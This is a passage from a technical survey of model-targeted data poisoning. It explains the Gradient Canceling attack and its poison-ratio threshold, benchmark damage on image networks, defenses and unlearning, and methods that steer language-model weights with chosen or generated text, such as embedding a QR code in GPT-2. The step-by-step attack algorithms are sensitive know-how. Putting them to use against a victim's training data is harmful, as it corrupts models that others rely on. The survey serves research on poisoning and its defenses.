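so the average clean gradient is $(0,2/15)$. Then $q=2\ln2\times2/15\approx0.185$, and $\tau\approx0.185/0.278\approx0.66$. (The paper has 0.67, because it rounds an intermediate constant.)

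With three clean points, a ratio of 0.66 amounts to 1.99 poison points, so one point cannot be enough, but two are. The attacker adds two copies of $(0,1)$ with a positive label, which makes four of the five points positive and the fitted probability exactly 4/5. Reaching this model changes no predictions, yet it requires the attacker to add two-thirds as much data as the victim already has.

Lu and colleagues ran Gradient Canceling on this example at a poison ratio of 0.52. The attack never brought the gradient to zero for the doubled model at any learning rate they tried. They then divided the target's weights by 1.1, which lowers the threshold to about 0.51, and the attack succeeded immediately.

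### Why less confident models are easier to reach

Multiplying all of a linear classifier's weights by the same positive number never changes its predictions, but changes the logistic loss. A model that is wrong and very confident has a high loss on the clean data, and the poison has to offset the resulting gradients.

In the formula for $q$, a clean point that the target misclassifies at a margin of $-1$ adds 0.73 to the clean total, and the attacker needs at least 2.6 poison points to offset it. At a margin of $-5$, the attacker needs almost 18. Each clean point that the target classifies correctly helps the attacker by lowering the total, but by no more than 0.278.

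Scaling down the target model's weights lowers the threshold at least proportionally. Let $\varphi(c)$ be the average clean loss of the model $c\,\theta_p$, for which $q$ equals $c\,\varphi'(c)$. Because the loss is convex, the slope $\varphi'(c)$ falls or stays the same as $c$ decreases, so halving the weights cuts the threshold to half or less. In the three-point example, it falls from 0.66 to zero.

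This greatly limits how useful $\tau$ is for assessing damage to a binary logistic regression. The threshold applies to particular weights, and every damaging classifier has a less confident version that makes identical predictions and has a threshold as close to zero as the attacker likes. The attacker can choose that version as the target. If features are unrestricted, the attacker can therefore induce any pattern of predictions that a linear model can produce, however small the poison ratio.

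### Adding a penalty

Lu and colleagues derive $\tau$ for training without a penalty. If the victim adds the usual penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the average loss, the same steps give

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{q+\lambda\|\theta_p\|^2}{0.278-\lambda\|\theta_p\|^2}$$

whenever the denominator is positive. The penalty enters twice, because it shortens the target and because its weight in the total grows with each added point. If $\lambda\|\theta_p\|^2$ exceeds 0.278, the penalty outweighs the most that any data could contribute, and the target is not attainable. With $\lambda=0.09$, for example, no dataset can produce a logistic regression whose weight vector is longer than about 1.76.

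The constant 0.278 had already appeared in research on machine teaching, where a benevolent teacher designs a training set to produce a particular model. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, find the smallest training set that produces a given model exactly. There are no clean data to overcome, only a penalty, and they add it to the sum of the losses, so that it does not grow with the number of points. For models without an intercept, the minimum is

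- 1 point for linear regression with this penalty,
- $\lambda\|\theta_p\|^2$ points, rounded up, for a support vector machine,
- $\lambda\|\theta_p\|^2/0.278$ points, rounded up, for logistic regression.

For a target of length 2 and $\lambda=1$, these come to 1, 4 and 15 points. The divisors are the largest contributions per point from the table of losses. Again, a more confident model requires more data. Liu and Zhu show that one point is enough for both classifiers if the teacher only needs the right decision boundary and so accepts any positive multiple of the target.

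### More than two classes

With $c$ classes, the model has a column of weights for each class and gives each class a score. Softmax turns the scores $h_1,\dots,h_c$ into probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_c$, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the labeled class's probability. If class $i$ is the label, the inner product of one point's gradient with the target is

$$\sum_k p_kh_k-h_i,$$

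the average score, weighted by probability, minus the score of the labeled class. A useful poison point makes this as negative as possible. Lu and colleagues prove that it can't fall below $-W\!\big(\tfrac{c-1}{e}\big)$, a value it reaches when all the wrong classes have equal scores. The condition becomes

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\tau(c)=\max\left\{\frac{\langle\theta_p,g_c\rangle}{W\!\big(\tfrac{c-1}{e}\big)},\,0\right\},$$

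where $\langle\theta_p,g_c\rangle$ multiplies the two arrays of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.

| Classes | $W((c-1)/e)$ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.463 |
| 10 | 1.10 |
| 200 | 3.15 |

With more classes, one point can contribute more, because many wrong classes together keep a sizable share of the probability even when each scores well below the right one. For the same clean inner product, the threshold for ten classes is about a quarter of the threshold for two. Xu and colleagues misprint the formula's $W((c-1)/e)$ as $W(c-1/e)$. For ten classes, this would make the threshold 36% lower, which is still a valid limit but a weaker one.

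For more than two classes, the condition is necessary but no longer sufficient. Multiplying the gradient equation by the weights gives a $c\times c$ matrix whose entries must all be zero. The threshold comes from the matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, which can be zero even when the matrix isn't (for example, when the diagonal entries are 3 and $-3$). With ten classes, the attacker may therefore satisfy the trace condition behind $\tau(10)$ and still find no poison that makes every entry zero.

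Lu and colleagues give a condition on the full matrix that is necessary and sufficient, provided the matrix for the clean data is invertible. With cross-entropy, the clean-data matrix is never invertible, because the probabilities and the label vector each sum to 1, so the columns of every gradient add up to zero. One can fix this by measuring all scores relative to one reference class, which removes the redundant column.

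### Neural networks

The last layer of a typical classification network is a linear model applied to features that the earlier layers compute. Its gradient has to vanish at the target just as a linear model's does, so $\tau(c)$, computed from the last layer, remains a valid lower limit for the whole network. It leaves out three other obstacles:

- The gradients for all the earlier layers must vanish too, with the same poison points.
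- The attacker chooses an input image, and the network determines its features. Some feature vectors may not correspond to any image.
- The loss isn't convex, so a zero gradient doesn't make the target a minimum.

The equation also implies a minimum number of distinct poison points. Each point contributes a last-layer gradient of rank one, so every column is a multiple of the same vector. The poison must therefore include at least as many distinct points as the rank of the clean gradient. With ten classes and cross-entropy, this rank is at most nine.

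In their tests on image models, Lu and colleagues used the two-class constant 0.278 even for networks with 10 or 200 classes, because they found that it predicted the results much better than $\tau(c)$. The two-class constant may be a good rule of thumb, but the proof for many classes supports only the lower threshold. If an attack fails just below the two-class value, the cause may be a poor search.

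### The threshold as a limit of the lower bound

The threshold and the lower bound on poison counts look unrelated, but the first is a special case of the second. Without a penalty, the bound that Suya and colleagues prove is

$$z(\theta)=\frac{L(\theta_p;D_c)-L(\theta;D_c)}{D(\theta,\theta_p)}$$

for any comparison model $\theta$. Choose as the comparison model a slightly shrunken copy of the target, $\theta=(1-s)\theta_p$ with a small positive $s$. Suppose that $q$ is positive.

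The numerator is the decrease in clean loss from shrinking the target. To first order in $s$ it equals $s\,n\,q$, and it never exceeds this value because the loss is convex.

The denominator is the largest amount by which shrinking the target can raise the loss on one point. For a logistic loss, convexity at $\theta_p$ shows that the loss on a point with margin $m$ rises by at least $s\,m/(1+e^m)$. Convexity at the shrunken model gives a matching upper limit. Together they yield

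$$0.278\,s\;\le\;D\big((1-s)\theta_p,\,\theta_p\big)\;\le\;\frac{0.278\,s}{1-s}.$$

Dividing and letting $s$ go to zero, the factors of $s$ cancel:

$$\lim_{s\to0}z\big((1-s)\theta_p\big)=\frac{n\,q}{0.278}=n\tau.$$

In the three-point example, shrinking the target by half gives a bound of 0.78 poison points. Shrinking it by a tenth gives 1.73, and the limit as the shrinkage approaches zero is 1.99. No shrunken copy can give a bound above this limit, $n\tau$, because the numerator is at most $s\,n\,q$ and the denominator is at least $0.278\,s$.

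This also explains why $\tau$ is easy to compute. The general bound is hard to compute because its denominator requires a search over all allowed points when the comparison model is arbitrary. If the comparison model is a shrunken copy of the target, only the margin matters, so the search reduces to maximizing over one number.

Other comparison models can give a higher bound only when the attacker's choice of features is restricted, because with unrestricted features, poison at a ratio of $\tau$ already reaches the target.

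### Bounded inputs

Real features usually have limits, which can raise the required ratio far above $\tau$. At the threshold, a poison point must have a margin of 1.278 at the target, so its feature vector must be at least $1.278/\|\theta_p\|$ long. Halving the target's weights doubles that length, so a less confident target requires fewer but more extreme poison points.

Suppose a model has one weight and no intercept. All 100 clean points are at $x=1$, with 80 positive and 20 negative, so the clean weight is $\ln4\approx1.39$. The attacker wants a weight of $-0.1$, which makes the negative label slightly more likely at $x=1$. The threshold on the poison ratio is 0.12, and 12 positive poison points near $x=-10.3$ produce this model. If the system accepts only values of $x$ between $-1$ and 1, the best poison points are negatives at $x=1$. The odds at $x=1$ must fall to $e^{-0.1}\approx0.905$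 positives per negative. With 80 positives, this requires 88.4 negatives, 68.4 of them poison, so the poison ratio is 0.68.

An intercept restricts the attacker in the same way, because the attacker can't change the constant 1 that goes with it. In the three-point example, Lu and colleagues halve the clean optimum to $(0,\tfrac12\ln2)$, find a threshold of zero, and place the poison at a multiple of the clean gradient, which changes the constant coordinate. If the constant must stay at 1, the data needs $\sqrt2$ positives for every negative. It already has two positives and one negative, so the attacker must add 0.41 negatives, a ratio of 0.14.

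The threshold remains a correct lower limit in both examples. Only the promise that every higher ratio is enough depends on unrestricted features.

### Near misses and damage

A zero gradient is not enough for neural networks, and Lu and colleagues note that one could add requirements on curvature or stability to the definition. In their replies to reviewers, *ICML 2023 rebuttal* (2023), they argue that computing an exact condition for non-convex models would be infeasible.

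Lu and colleagues also narrowed the paper's claims in their replies. When one reviewer objected that an attack can succeed without producing any chosen model, they agreed, added "Model-Targeted" to the title, and explained that they call an attack successful only if it produces the target model. An attacker below the threshold may still cause a similar drop in accuracy.

Elsewhere, the replies make a claim stronger than the theorem, that an attacker below $\tau$ can't get close to the target either. The three-point example contradicts this. At a ratio of 0.52, the attacker can't reach $(0,1.39)$ but can reach $(0,1.26)$, whose weights are only 9% smaller and whose predictions are identical.

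As with the lower bound, ruling out damage requires checking every model that causes it. Lu and colleagues also define reachability for a set of such models, and credit a reviewer with pointing out that checking them all may not be computationally feasible.

According to the *ICML 2023 rebuttal*, an older result in learning theory shows that for almost any class of models, there is some data distribution on which an adversary who corrupts a fraction $\eta$ of the data can force a test error of at least $2\eta$. The proof uses artificial distributions with all the data at two points. It shows that some problem is this vulnerable, whereas $\tau$ can be computed for a victim's actual dataset and each target model.

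## Gradient Canceling: the attack on neural networks

The KKT attack works best against two-class support vector machines, and the greedy attack had little success against neural networks. Gradient Canceling, the attack that Lu and colleagues used to test their threshold, works with any loss that has a gradient, so it also applies to large networks. It searches for poison that comes as close as possible to satisfying the reachability equation, $g_c+\varepsilon g_p=0$.

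### How the search works

The attacker begins with a target $\theta_p$, which Lu and colleagues made by overwriting a clean model's weights directly. The search then has five steps:

1. Compute $g_c$, the average gradient of the clean data at the target. This takes one pass over the data, and the result never changes.
2. Copy a random sample of $\varepsilon n$ clean points, including their labels.
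3. Compute the copies' average gradient $g_p$ at the target, and the leftover $r=g_c+\varepsilon g_p$.
4. Move the features of every copy a small step in the direction that shortens $r$. Leave the labels alone.
5. If the poison has to respect limits, such as a range of valid pixel values, move any offending point back to the nearest allowed one. Return to step 3.

The move in step 4 is

$$x_j\;\leftarrow\;x_j-\frac{\eta}{n}\Big[\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_p;x_j,y_j)\Big]^{\top} r,$$

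where $\eta$ is the step size. The matrix in brackets describes how the point's gradient changes when its features change. For a network it would have one row per parameter and one column per pixel, far too many entries to store. But the attacker only needs its product with $r$, and standard software computes that product for about the cost of an ordinary gradient.

The attacker never retrains a model during the search, because the search uses only gradients at the fixed parameters $\theta_p$. The only training run is the victim's, after the poison is finished.

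Lu and colleagues note that the problem is convex if the attacker can choose any probability distribution over poison points, because $g_p$ is then a weighted average and the attacker only adjusts the weights. They describe an algorithm for this version that repeatedly adds the point that best opposes the gradient that remains. However, finding that point is hard for a neural network, and the attacker would still have to turn the weighted points into an ordinary dataset. They therefore give every point equal weight and move the points instead, which makes the problem non-convex, so the search can get stuck.

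### Twenty points and ten points

The earlier model with one weight and no intercept shows what happens above and below the threshold. All 100 clean points are at $x=1$, and 80 of them are positive. The clean model labels every point positive, which gives it 80% accuracy. The target weight of $-0.1$ labels every point negative, which lowers accuracy to 20%. At this target, the clean gradients sum to $-32.5$.

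Suppose the attacker adds 20 copies of a positive point. Each copy at first contributes $-0.525$ to the gradient, which adds to the gradient it should cancel. As the search lowers $x$, the contribution rises, passing zero at $x=0$ and reaching the required 1.625 at about $x=-4.07$. Training on all 120 points then returns exactly $-0.1$.

With ten copies, the poison ratio is 0.1, just below the threshold of 0.12. Each point would have to contribute 3.25, but a point can contribute at most about 2.785, at $x=-12.8$. The search stops there, leaving 4.65 of the clean gradient uncanceled. Training returns a weight of about $-0.085$, so the attack misses its target, but it does all the damage the attacker wanted because the model still labels everything negative and is right 20% of the time.

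### How it differs from earlier attacks

The KKT attack tries to solve the same equation with only two distinct points and a convex solver. Gradient Canceling moves every point separately and keeps the random sample's mix of classes. It therefore avoids the grid search that becomes infeasible with ten classes, but it lacks the solver's guarantee of finding the best poison.

Lu and colleagues compared their attack with two others. One is total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), which has no target model and comes from *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that TGDA alternates between updating the poison to raise the loss on a validation set and updating the model to lower its training loss. The poison update has to account for how the model will change in response,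 which again involves the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives.

The other baseline, gradient matching, comes from Geiping and colleagues' work on targeted poisoning. It uses a reversed loss that rewards wrong answers. If a model assigns probability $p$ to the correct class, the ordinary loss is $-\log p$ and the reversed loss is $-\log(1-p)$. The attacker looks for poison whose gradient under the ordinary loss points the same way as the clean data's gradient under the reversed loss, so that training on the poison pushes the model toward errors.

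Gradient matching resembles Gradient Canceling, but the two losses can have gradients of very different sizes, so the attacker can usually match only their direction. The attack does not determine where training will end. On the small regression dataset where Gradient Canceling matched the target at every poison ratio, gradient matching produced a different line each time.

### Accuracy after retraining

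The main tests used three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). The victim models ranged from logistic regression to 18- and 34-layer ResNets, a standard family of deep image networks. For each attack, Lu and colleagues added the poison to the clean data, retrained the model from scratch with the same random seed, and measured the drop in test accuracy. The poison kept its original labels, and its pixels could take any value.

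All drops below are in percentage points, and GC stands for Gradient Canceling.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Target's drop | $\tau$ | GC, $\varepsilon=0.03$ | GC, $\varepsilon=1$ | GC, $\varepsilon=\tau$ | TGDA, $\varepsilon=0.03$ | Gradient matching, $\varepsilon=0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 70.87 | 1.15 | 22.97 | 67.01 | 69.66 | 2.79 | 3.33 |
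| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 20.03 | 2.48 | 6.10 | 12.05 | 19.05 | 1.50 | 2.82 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 24.78 | 0.98 | 9.55 | 23.80 | 23.77 | 1.11 | 2.01 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 21.69 | 1.29 | 13.73 | 18.33 | 19.98 | 5.54 | 6.01 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 24.77 | 1.08 | 13.22 | 20.15 | 22.79 | 4.42 | 5.53 |

At a poisoning ratio of 0.03, Gradient Canceling does between two and nine times as much damage as either baseline. Its lead can shrink at higher ratios. On ResNet-18 with a ratio of 1, TGDA lowers the victim's accuracy by 17.21 points and Gradient Canceling lowers it by 18.33.

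Much of Gradient Canceling's advantage over TGDA comes from the target models. Lu and colleagues also aimed Gradient Canceling at the models that TGDA produced with a ratio of 1. On MNIST with a ratio of 0.03, accuracy then fell by 2.66 points for logistic regression, 1.39 for the three-layer network and 0.98 for the convolutional one. Each drop was slightly smaller than the one TGDA achieved by itself at that ratio.

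Letting the attacker replace clean points instead of adding to them made little difference. At a ratio of 0.03, the drop for logistic regression went from 22.97 to 23.10 points. The removed points were chosen at random, though, so an attacker who removed the most useful ones might gain more.

For the neural networks, the evidence that training reached the target model is the drop in accuracy, but other models could produce the same drop. The results at $\varepsilon=\tau$ therefore show that Gradient Canceling can nearly match the target's drop in accuracy, but not that it reproduces the target's parameters.

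### Heavy damage far below the threshold

Lu and colleagues also ran the attack where their theory predicts failure. On MNIST, they fixed the ratio at 1 and tried targets with different thresholds $\tau$. When $\tau$ was above 1, the gradient at the target shrank at first, then leveled off above zero. They got the same result when they fixed the targets and varied the ratio. The size of the remaining gradient depended on how far the ratio was below $\tau$.

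But the attack still lowered accuracy substantially on logistic regression and both ResNets at ratios far below $\tau$. At a ratio of 0.03, less than a thirtieth of $\tau$ for all three models, it achieved 32% of the target's drop on logistic regression, 63% on ResNet-18 and 53% on ResNet-34. At a ratio of 0.1, still less than a tenth of $\tau$, logistic regression lost 63.83 points out of a possible 70.87.

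So $\tau$ limits exact reproduction of a target but is a poor guide to damage. A defender who computed $\tau=1.15$ and concluded that 3% poison was harmless would lose almost 23 points of accuracy.

The thresholds in the table may be too high, because they use the two-class constant of 0.278. The constants that Lu and colleagues can prove for 10 and 200 classes give thresholds of about 0.29 for logistic regression, 0.33 for ResNet-18 and 0.10 for ResNet-34. A ratio of 0.03 is still well below all three.

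The logistic regression model that TGDA produced with a ratio of 1 has a listed threshold of 2.33, calculated with the two-class constant. If the victim's training had converged, that model was reachable at a ratio of 1, so its true threshold can't be higher than 1. The ten-class constant gives 0.59, which is consistent with that limit. When aimed at this model with a ratio of 1, Gradient Canceling achieved a drop of only 5.53 points, compared with TGDA's 8.97. Some of its failures below the listed threshold may therefore have occurred because its search missed poisoned data that would have worked.

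Scaling the target down gives more evidence that an attack can do damage without reaching its target exactly. Halving the weights of the logistic regression target leaves its predictions unchanged and lowers the threshold $\tau$ from 1.15 to 0.54. With 3% poison, the drop in accuracy rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points. With a poison ratio of 1, the drop reached 79.55 points, more than the 70.87 that the target itself would cause. So even above the threshold, training produced a different model from the target, and it happened to be less accurate.

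### Defenses

Image files can store only a fixed range of pixel values, so an attacker who submits ordinary images has to clip the poison to that range. On logistic regression, clipping cuts the damage roughly in half. The table gives the drop in accuracy on MNIST with and without clipping, and with and without Sever, a defense that removes suspicious training points. (The first figure is 22.79 here and 22.97 in the main results, and Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

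| Poison ratio | No limits | No limits, after Sever | Clipped | Clipped, after Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| 0.1 | 63.83 | 59.79 | 26.77 | 25.53 |
| 1 | 67.01 | 65.01 | 28.99 | 27.89 |

Sever finds the direction in which the training points' gradients vary most and discards the points that lie farthest along it. It recovers 9.98 points of accuracy against unclipped poison at a ratio of 0.03, but only 4.04 at a ratio of 0.1. A small amount of poison has to be extreme to cancel the clean gradient, which makes it easier to detect. When clipping removes the most extreme values, Sever recovers only 1.62 points.

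Two other defenses barely helped. Removing data points by their estimated influence recovered 0.80 points at a ratio of 0.03, and training on randomly perturbed copies of the data recovered 0.20.

Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training data into many separate parts, trains one classifier on each and combines their predictions by vote, so a poison point can corrupt only one vote. Lu and colleagues tested it with 1,200 and 3,000 parts at a ratio of 0.008. With 3,000 parts, it cut the attack's effect on logistic regression from 8.25 points to 4.21. But each classifier learns from very few images, so clean accuracy also fell, from 92.35% to 89.97%.

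On the neural networks, this defense lowered accuracy more than the attack did. The undefended convolutional network still scored 96.36% after poisoning, while the voting classifiers with 1,200 parts scored 95.53% on data that had no poison.

### Frozen feature extractors

Many developers download a pre-trained image network, freeze it, and train only a linear layer on the features it computes. Lu, Yang and colleagues attacked this last layer on CIFAR-10. They used a ResNet-18 pre-trained on the same images and a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Clean accuracy was 89.71% with the ResNet-18 and 93.03% with the ResNet-50.

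| Attack at $\varepsilon=0.03$ | Drop, pre-trained on CIFAR-10 | Drop, pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Canceling on images, no limits | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient Canceling on images, with limits | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Gradient Canceling directly on features | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Feature matching | 6.30 | 21.53 |

Without limits on the poisoned images, the attack is stronger than it was on whole networks, but the images are meaningless noise with values about 100 times the normal size for ResNet-18 and 290 times for ResNet-50. Clipping the values and penalizing distance from the original image removes most of the damage.

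The third row shows that 3% poison would bring the last layer almost exactly to its target if the attacker could insert feature vectors directly. For ResNet-18, those features would be only slightly larger than normal. The hard part is finding acceptable images that produce them, which is one of the obstacles the threshold formula leaves out.

Lu, Yang and colleagues tried to get around it in stages. They first solved for the poison features, then adjusted real images until the frozen network gave them similar features. This is the feature matching in the last row. Its 21.53-point drop on the ImageNet network is misleading because about 12% of the poison images had abnormally large values. After a simple filter removed those images, the drop was 7.21 points. On a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, the drop after filtering was 6.33 points, compared with 40.12 for the attack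 without limits.

### Removing the poison afterwards

A developer who discovers the poison can delete it and retrain, but retraining a large model takes a lot of compute. Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen training points with less compute. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of them, giving each a full list of the poison points and up to a tenth of the original training compute.

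One test used Gradient Canceling on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Poisoning 750, 1,000 or 1,250 of the 50,000 training images left the model with an accuracy of 81.67%, 77.20% or 69.62%, respectively. Retraining from scratch without the poison for ten epochs (passes over the data) gave 89.24%.

No method matched that, but the simplest came close. Ten more epochs of ordinary training on the clean data brought the three models to 87.71%, 87.57% and 86.69%. More elaborate methods often made the models worse. Resetting and retraining only the last layers left accuracy at about 50% or lower, and two methods that push the model away from the poison reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

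The paper's title therefore overstates the case for this attack, though it fits the paper's results on other kinds of poisoning. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves a model a long way, and in directions that clean gradients can't reverse. Their evidence for the second idea comes from a simple linear regression. That idea doesn't fit the success of clean training against Gradient Canceling, and the attack's equation suggests why. At the target, the poison's gradient balances a nonzero clean gradient. Once the developer removes the poison, nothing opposes the clean gradient, and it starts pulling the model back.

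### A stronger attack without a target

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that their objective-driven attack beat Gradient Canceling, which they call the best known attack, by an order of magnitude on CIFAR-10. They replace some of the training images with poison and compute how changing each poison pixel would affect the validation loss, tracing the effect back through the entire training run. They then adjust the poison, train a new model from random weights and repeat.

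That comparison can't be applied directly to the earlier results, because ten times the 13.73-point drop that Lu and colleagues found on ResNet-18 would be more than 100 points. Gradient Canceling must therefore have done much less damage in the newer test, perhaps because of a different victim or tighter limits on the pixels. Still, the result weakens one of the main arguments for fixing a target. Gradient Canceling spares the attacker repeated training runs, but an attacker with enough computing power for those runs may do far more harm.

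### Choosing or writing text to change a language model

Gradient Canceling moves each poison point in small steps, which is impossible with text because there is nothing halfway between two words. Researchers who want to steer a language model's weights through its training data have to select existing text or train another model to write new text.

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents SELECT, a method for finding a substitute for secret training data when a company publishes a model's weights both before and after fine-tuning. SELECT looks for public documents whose combined training step points from the first set of weights toward the second. It adds documents one at a time, taking account of those already chosen, because the documents that match best individually tend to be near-duplicates.

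A model trained on 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, chosen to imitate a model that sorts news articles into four topics, was 80% accurate, compared with 66% for a random selection and 88% for the original model. On a harder task with 14 classes, the model trained on the chosen passages reached 60% and the original 88%. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, SELECT lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.31 with random selection to 2.30, close to the original's 2.01. For a 1-billion-parameter version, picking the text with the lowest perplexity worked almost as well as SELECT (2.63 compared with 2.61).

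Morris and colleagues measure performance but don't report how close the weights came to the originals. They also have no clean data to overcome, so their results correspond to testing whether a model is attainable, which is easier than reaching it with poison mixed into clean data.

*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a Llama model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles, rewarding each paraphrase according to how much training on it would move another model toward a chosen goal. In one test, the goal was to put a QR code in the weights of GPT-2, an older language model. After GPT-2 trained on about 98,000 paraphrases, the signs of the changes in a 21-by-21 block of its output weights formed a code that a phone could scan. In a smaller test that drew the number 67 in the weights, the paraphrases still read like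 ordinary ones.

Thrush and colleagues' method gives very fine control over a small part of a model. The goal covered only the direction in which each of 441 weights moved, and GPT-2 trained on nothing but the generated text. The method also depends on details of the victim's training. When they computed the rewards for plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the optimizer most language models use, the generated data did not produce the intended effect. They warn that attackers could use the same approach for subtle poisoning, but they did not test it against a fixed set of clean data.

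## Altering existing records: a 2025 attack on transport models

The KKT attack, the greedy attack and Gradient Canceling add points to the clean data without changing it. The attacker in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* instead changes existing records. Intelligent transportation systems (ITS) learn from trips that phones and vehicles report. Someone who hacks a few of these devices, or the channel that carries their messages, can change the reports before they reach the training set. As in the earlier attacks, the attacker knows the data and the training procedure.

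### Training under constraints

Transport models often have to respect physical limits. A model of the queue at a traffic light, for example, may have to keep the rate at which the queue clears within a plausible range. Let $x$ now stand for the whole training set and $\bar x$ for its clean version. The victim's training is

$$S(x)=\arg\min_\theta\;g_0(x,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(x,\theta)\le 0\;\text{ or }\;g_i(x,\theta)=0.$$

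The solution mapping $S$ takes a dataset and returns the model trained on it. The objective $g_0$ is the usual loss, and the constraints $g_i$ can restrict the parameters alone or tie them to the data. Support vector machines fit this form too, because one can rewrite the hinge loss as constraints. The method requires training to have a locally unique solution, so it doesn't yet cover deep networks, where training can produce many different models.

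The attacker chooses a target $\theta_p=S(x^*)$, which some allowed dataset $x^*$ would produce. (The paper writes $y^*$ for the target.) The attacker doesn't know $x^*$ and searches for it by solving

$$\min_x\;G(x)=\|S(x)-\theta_p\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-\bar x\|\le\delta,\;\;x\in X.$$

The limit $\delta$ keeps the changes small enough to go unnoticed, and the set $X$ excludes impossible values, such as an acceleration too high for any truck. Because the problem still contains $S(x)$, the attacker has to retrain the model after every change, as Mei and Zhu did.

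### Slopes that depend on direction

To choose a change, the attacker needs to know how it would affect the trained model. Constraints on the model can make this effect harder to calculate. Suppose a model predicts the average of ten records but may never predict more than 1, and the records average exactly 1. Lowering one record by 0.5 lowers the prediction to 0.95, but raising it by 0.5 leaves the prediction at 1. The ordinary derivative doesn't exist here, because it would have to be the same in both directions, and the slope is 0.1 in one and 0 in the other.

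The semi-derivative measures the slope in one chosen direction $\Delta x$:

$$DS(x)(\Delta x)=\lim_{t\to0^+}\frac{S(x+t\,\Delta x)-S(x)}{t}.$$

To compute it, the attacker replaces the training problem near its current solution with a simpler one, in which the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear. Each constraint then falls into one of three groups:

- If the solution lies strictly inside the limit, the attacker can ignore the constraint.
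- If training is pressing against the limit, the parameters can only move along it.
- If the solution just touches the limit without pressing on it, the parameters can move along it or away from it, but not through it.

The solution of the simpler problem is the semi-derivative if the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent and the objective curves upward in the directions that the constraints allow. Under these conditions, the trained model is also Lipschitz continuous in the data, meaning that it changes by at most $K$ times the change in the data, for some constant $K$.

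An ordinary derivative can fail to exist only where the solution is exactly at a constraint's limit but is not held back by it. If the ten records average 1.2, the prediction stays at 1 after any small change, so the ordinary derivative is zero.

### One iteration

The attack changes one record at a time:

1. Nudge each record in a random direction and compute the semi-derivative of $G$. Choose the record with the largest effect, whether it raises or lowers $G$.
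2. For that record, find the allowed direction in which $G$ falls fastest.
3. Move the record a small step in that direction.
4. Retrain the model on the altered data, and repeat until the improvement becomes negligible or a limit stops the attack.

For example, take a regression $y=wx$ on the points $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$, where the attacker may change each $y$ by at most 1.5. The slope is $\sum xy/\sum x^2=14/14=1$, and the attacker wants a slope of 0.5. Changing a point's $y$ by one unit moves the slope by $x/14$, so the third point has the largest effect. The attacker lowers its $y$ step by step from 3 to 1.5, the lowest value allowed, which brings the slope to $9.5/14\approx0.68$. Of the points that can still change, the second has the largest effect. Lowering its $y$ to 0.75 brings the slope to $7/14=0.5$.

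### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The theorem guarantees convergence to the target itself. If the attacker moves in the best direction over all records at each step, with a suitable step size, then after $k$ steps

$$G(x^k)\;\le\;\Big(1-\frac{\sigma}{L}\Big)^{k}\,G(\bar x).$$

With $\sigma/L=0.1$, for instance, the squared distance to the target falls to a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps. (The main text reverses both differences in this inequality, which turns it into a lower bound on the distance. The appendix proof has it the right way round.)

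The assumptions are that

- some dataset within the attacker's limits produces the target,
- the set of allowed datasets is closed and bounded,
- $S$ is Lipschitz continuous,
- $G$ is strongly convex in the data, with constant $\sigma$, and its second-order directional derivatives never exceed $L$ in size.

The last assumption is far more demanding than it looks, because it requires the distance to the target to be strongly convex in the training data. The greedy attack's proof instead needs the victim's loss to be convex in the parameters, which is true of many simple models. According to the appendix, a squared distance satisfies the last assumption, but this distance is strongly convex in the parameters, not in the data that produce them.

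The three-point regression violates the strong convexity assumption. Raising the first point's $y$ by 3 and lowering the third's by 1 leaves $\sum xy$ unchanged, so the slope and $G$ stay the same, but a strongly convex function can't be flat along a line. Support vector machines violate the assumption too, since moving a record that is well outside the margin has no effect on the classifier. The bound $L$ is a separate problem because it rules out sudden jumps in the slope of $G$, which are the reason for using semi-derivatives.

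Without these assumptions, the attack may stop at a stationary point, where no small allowed change brings the model closer to the target. Suppose the ten records average 3, the prediction is still capped at 1, and the target is 0.5. Lowering every record by 2.5 would produce the target. But lowering the records slightly leaves the prediction at 1, so every semi-derivative is zero and the attack stops before changing any records. The main text has a corollary that any such point is a minimum of $G$, but the proof relies on convexity, which is missing from the corollary's assumptions.

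Costa and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on logistic regression with Spambase, a set of spam and legitimate emails. The attack found poisoned data that produced weights close to artificial target weights when the model was trained on it, though nobody proved that this solution was the best possible.

### Lane changes, trucks and queues

The 2025 experiment attacks a linear support vector machine that predicts whether a car will change lanes. The data were recorded every tenth of a second on the US-101 highway and come from NGSIM, a public collection of vehicle trajectories. The two features are the car's sideways speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. When trained on clean data, the classifier finds 93% of lane changes with no false alarms, and its weights are $-7.64$ and $-13.34$.

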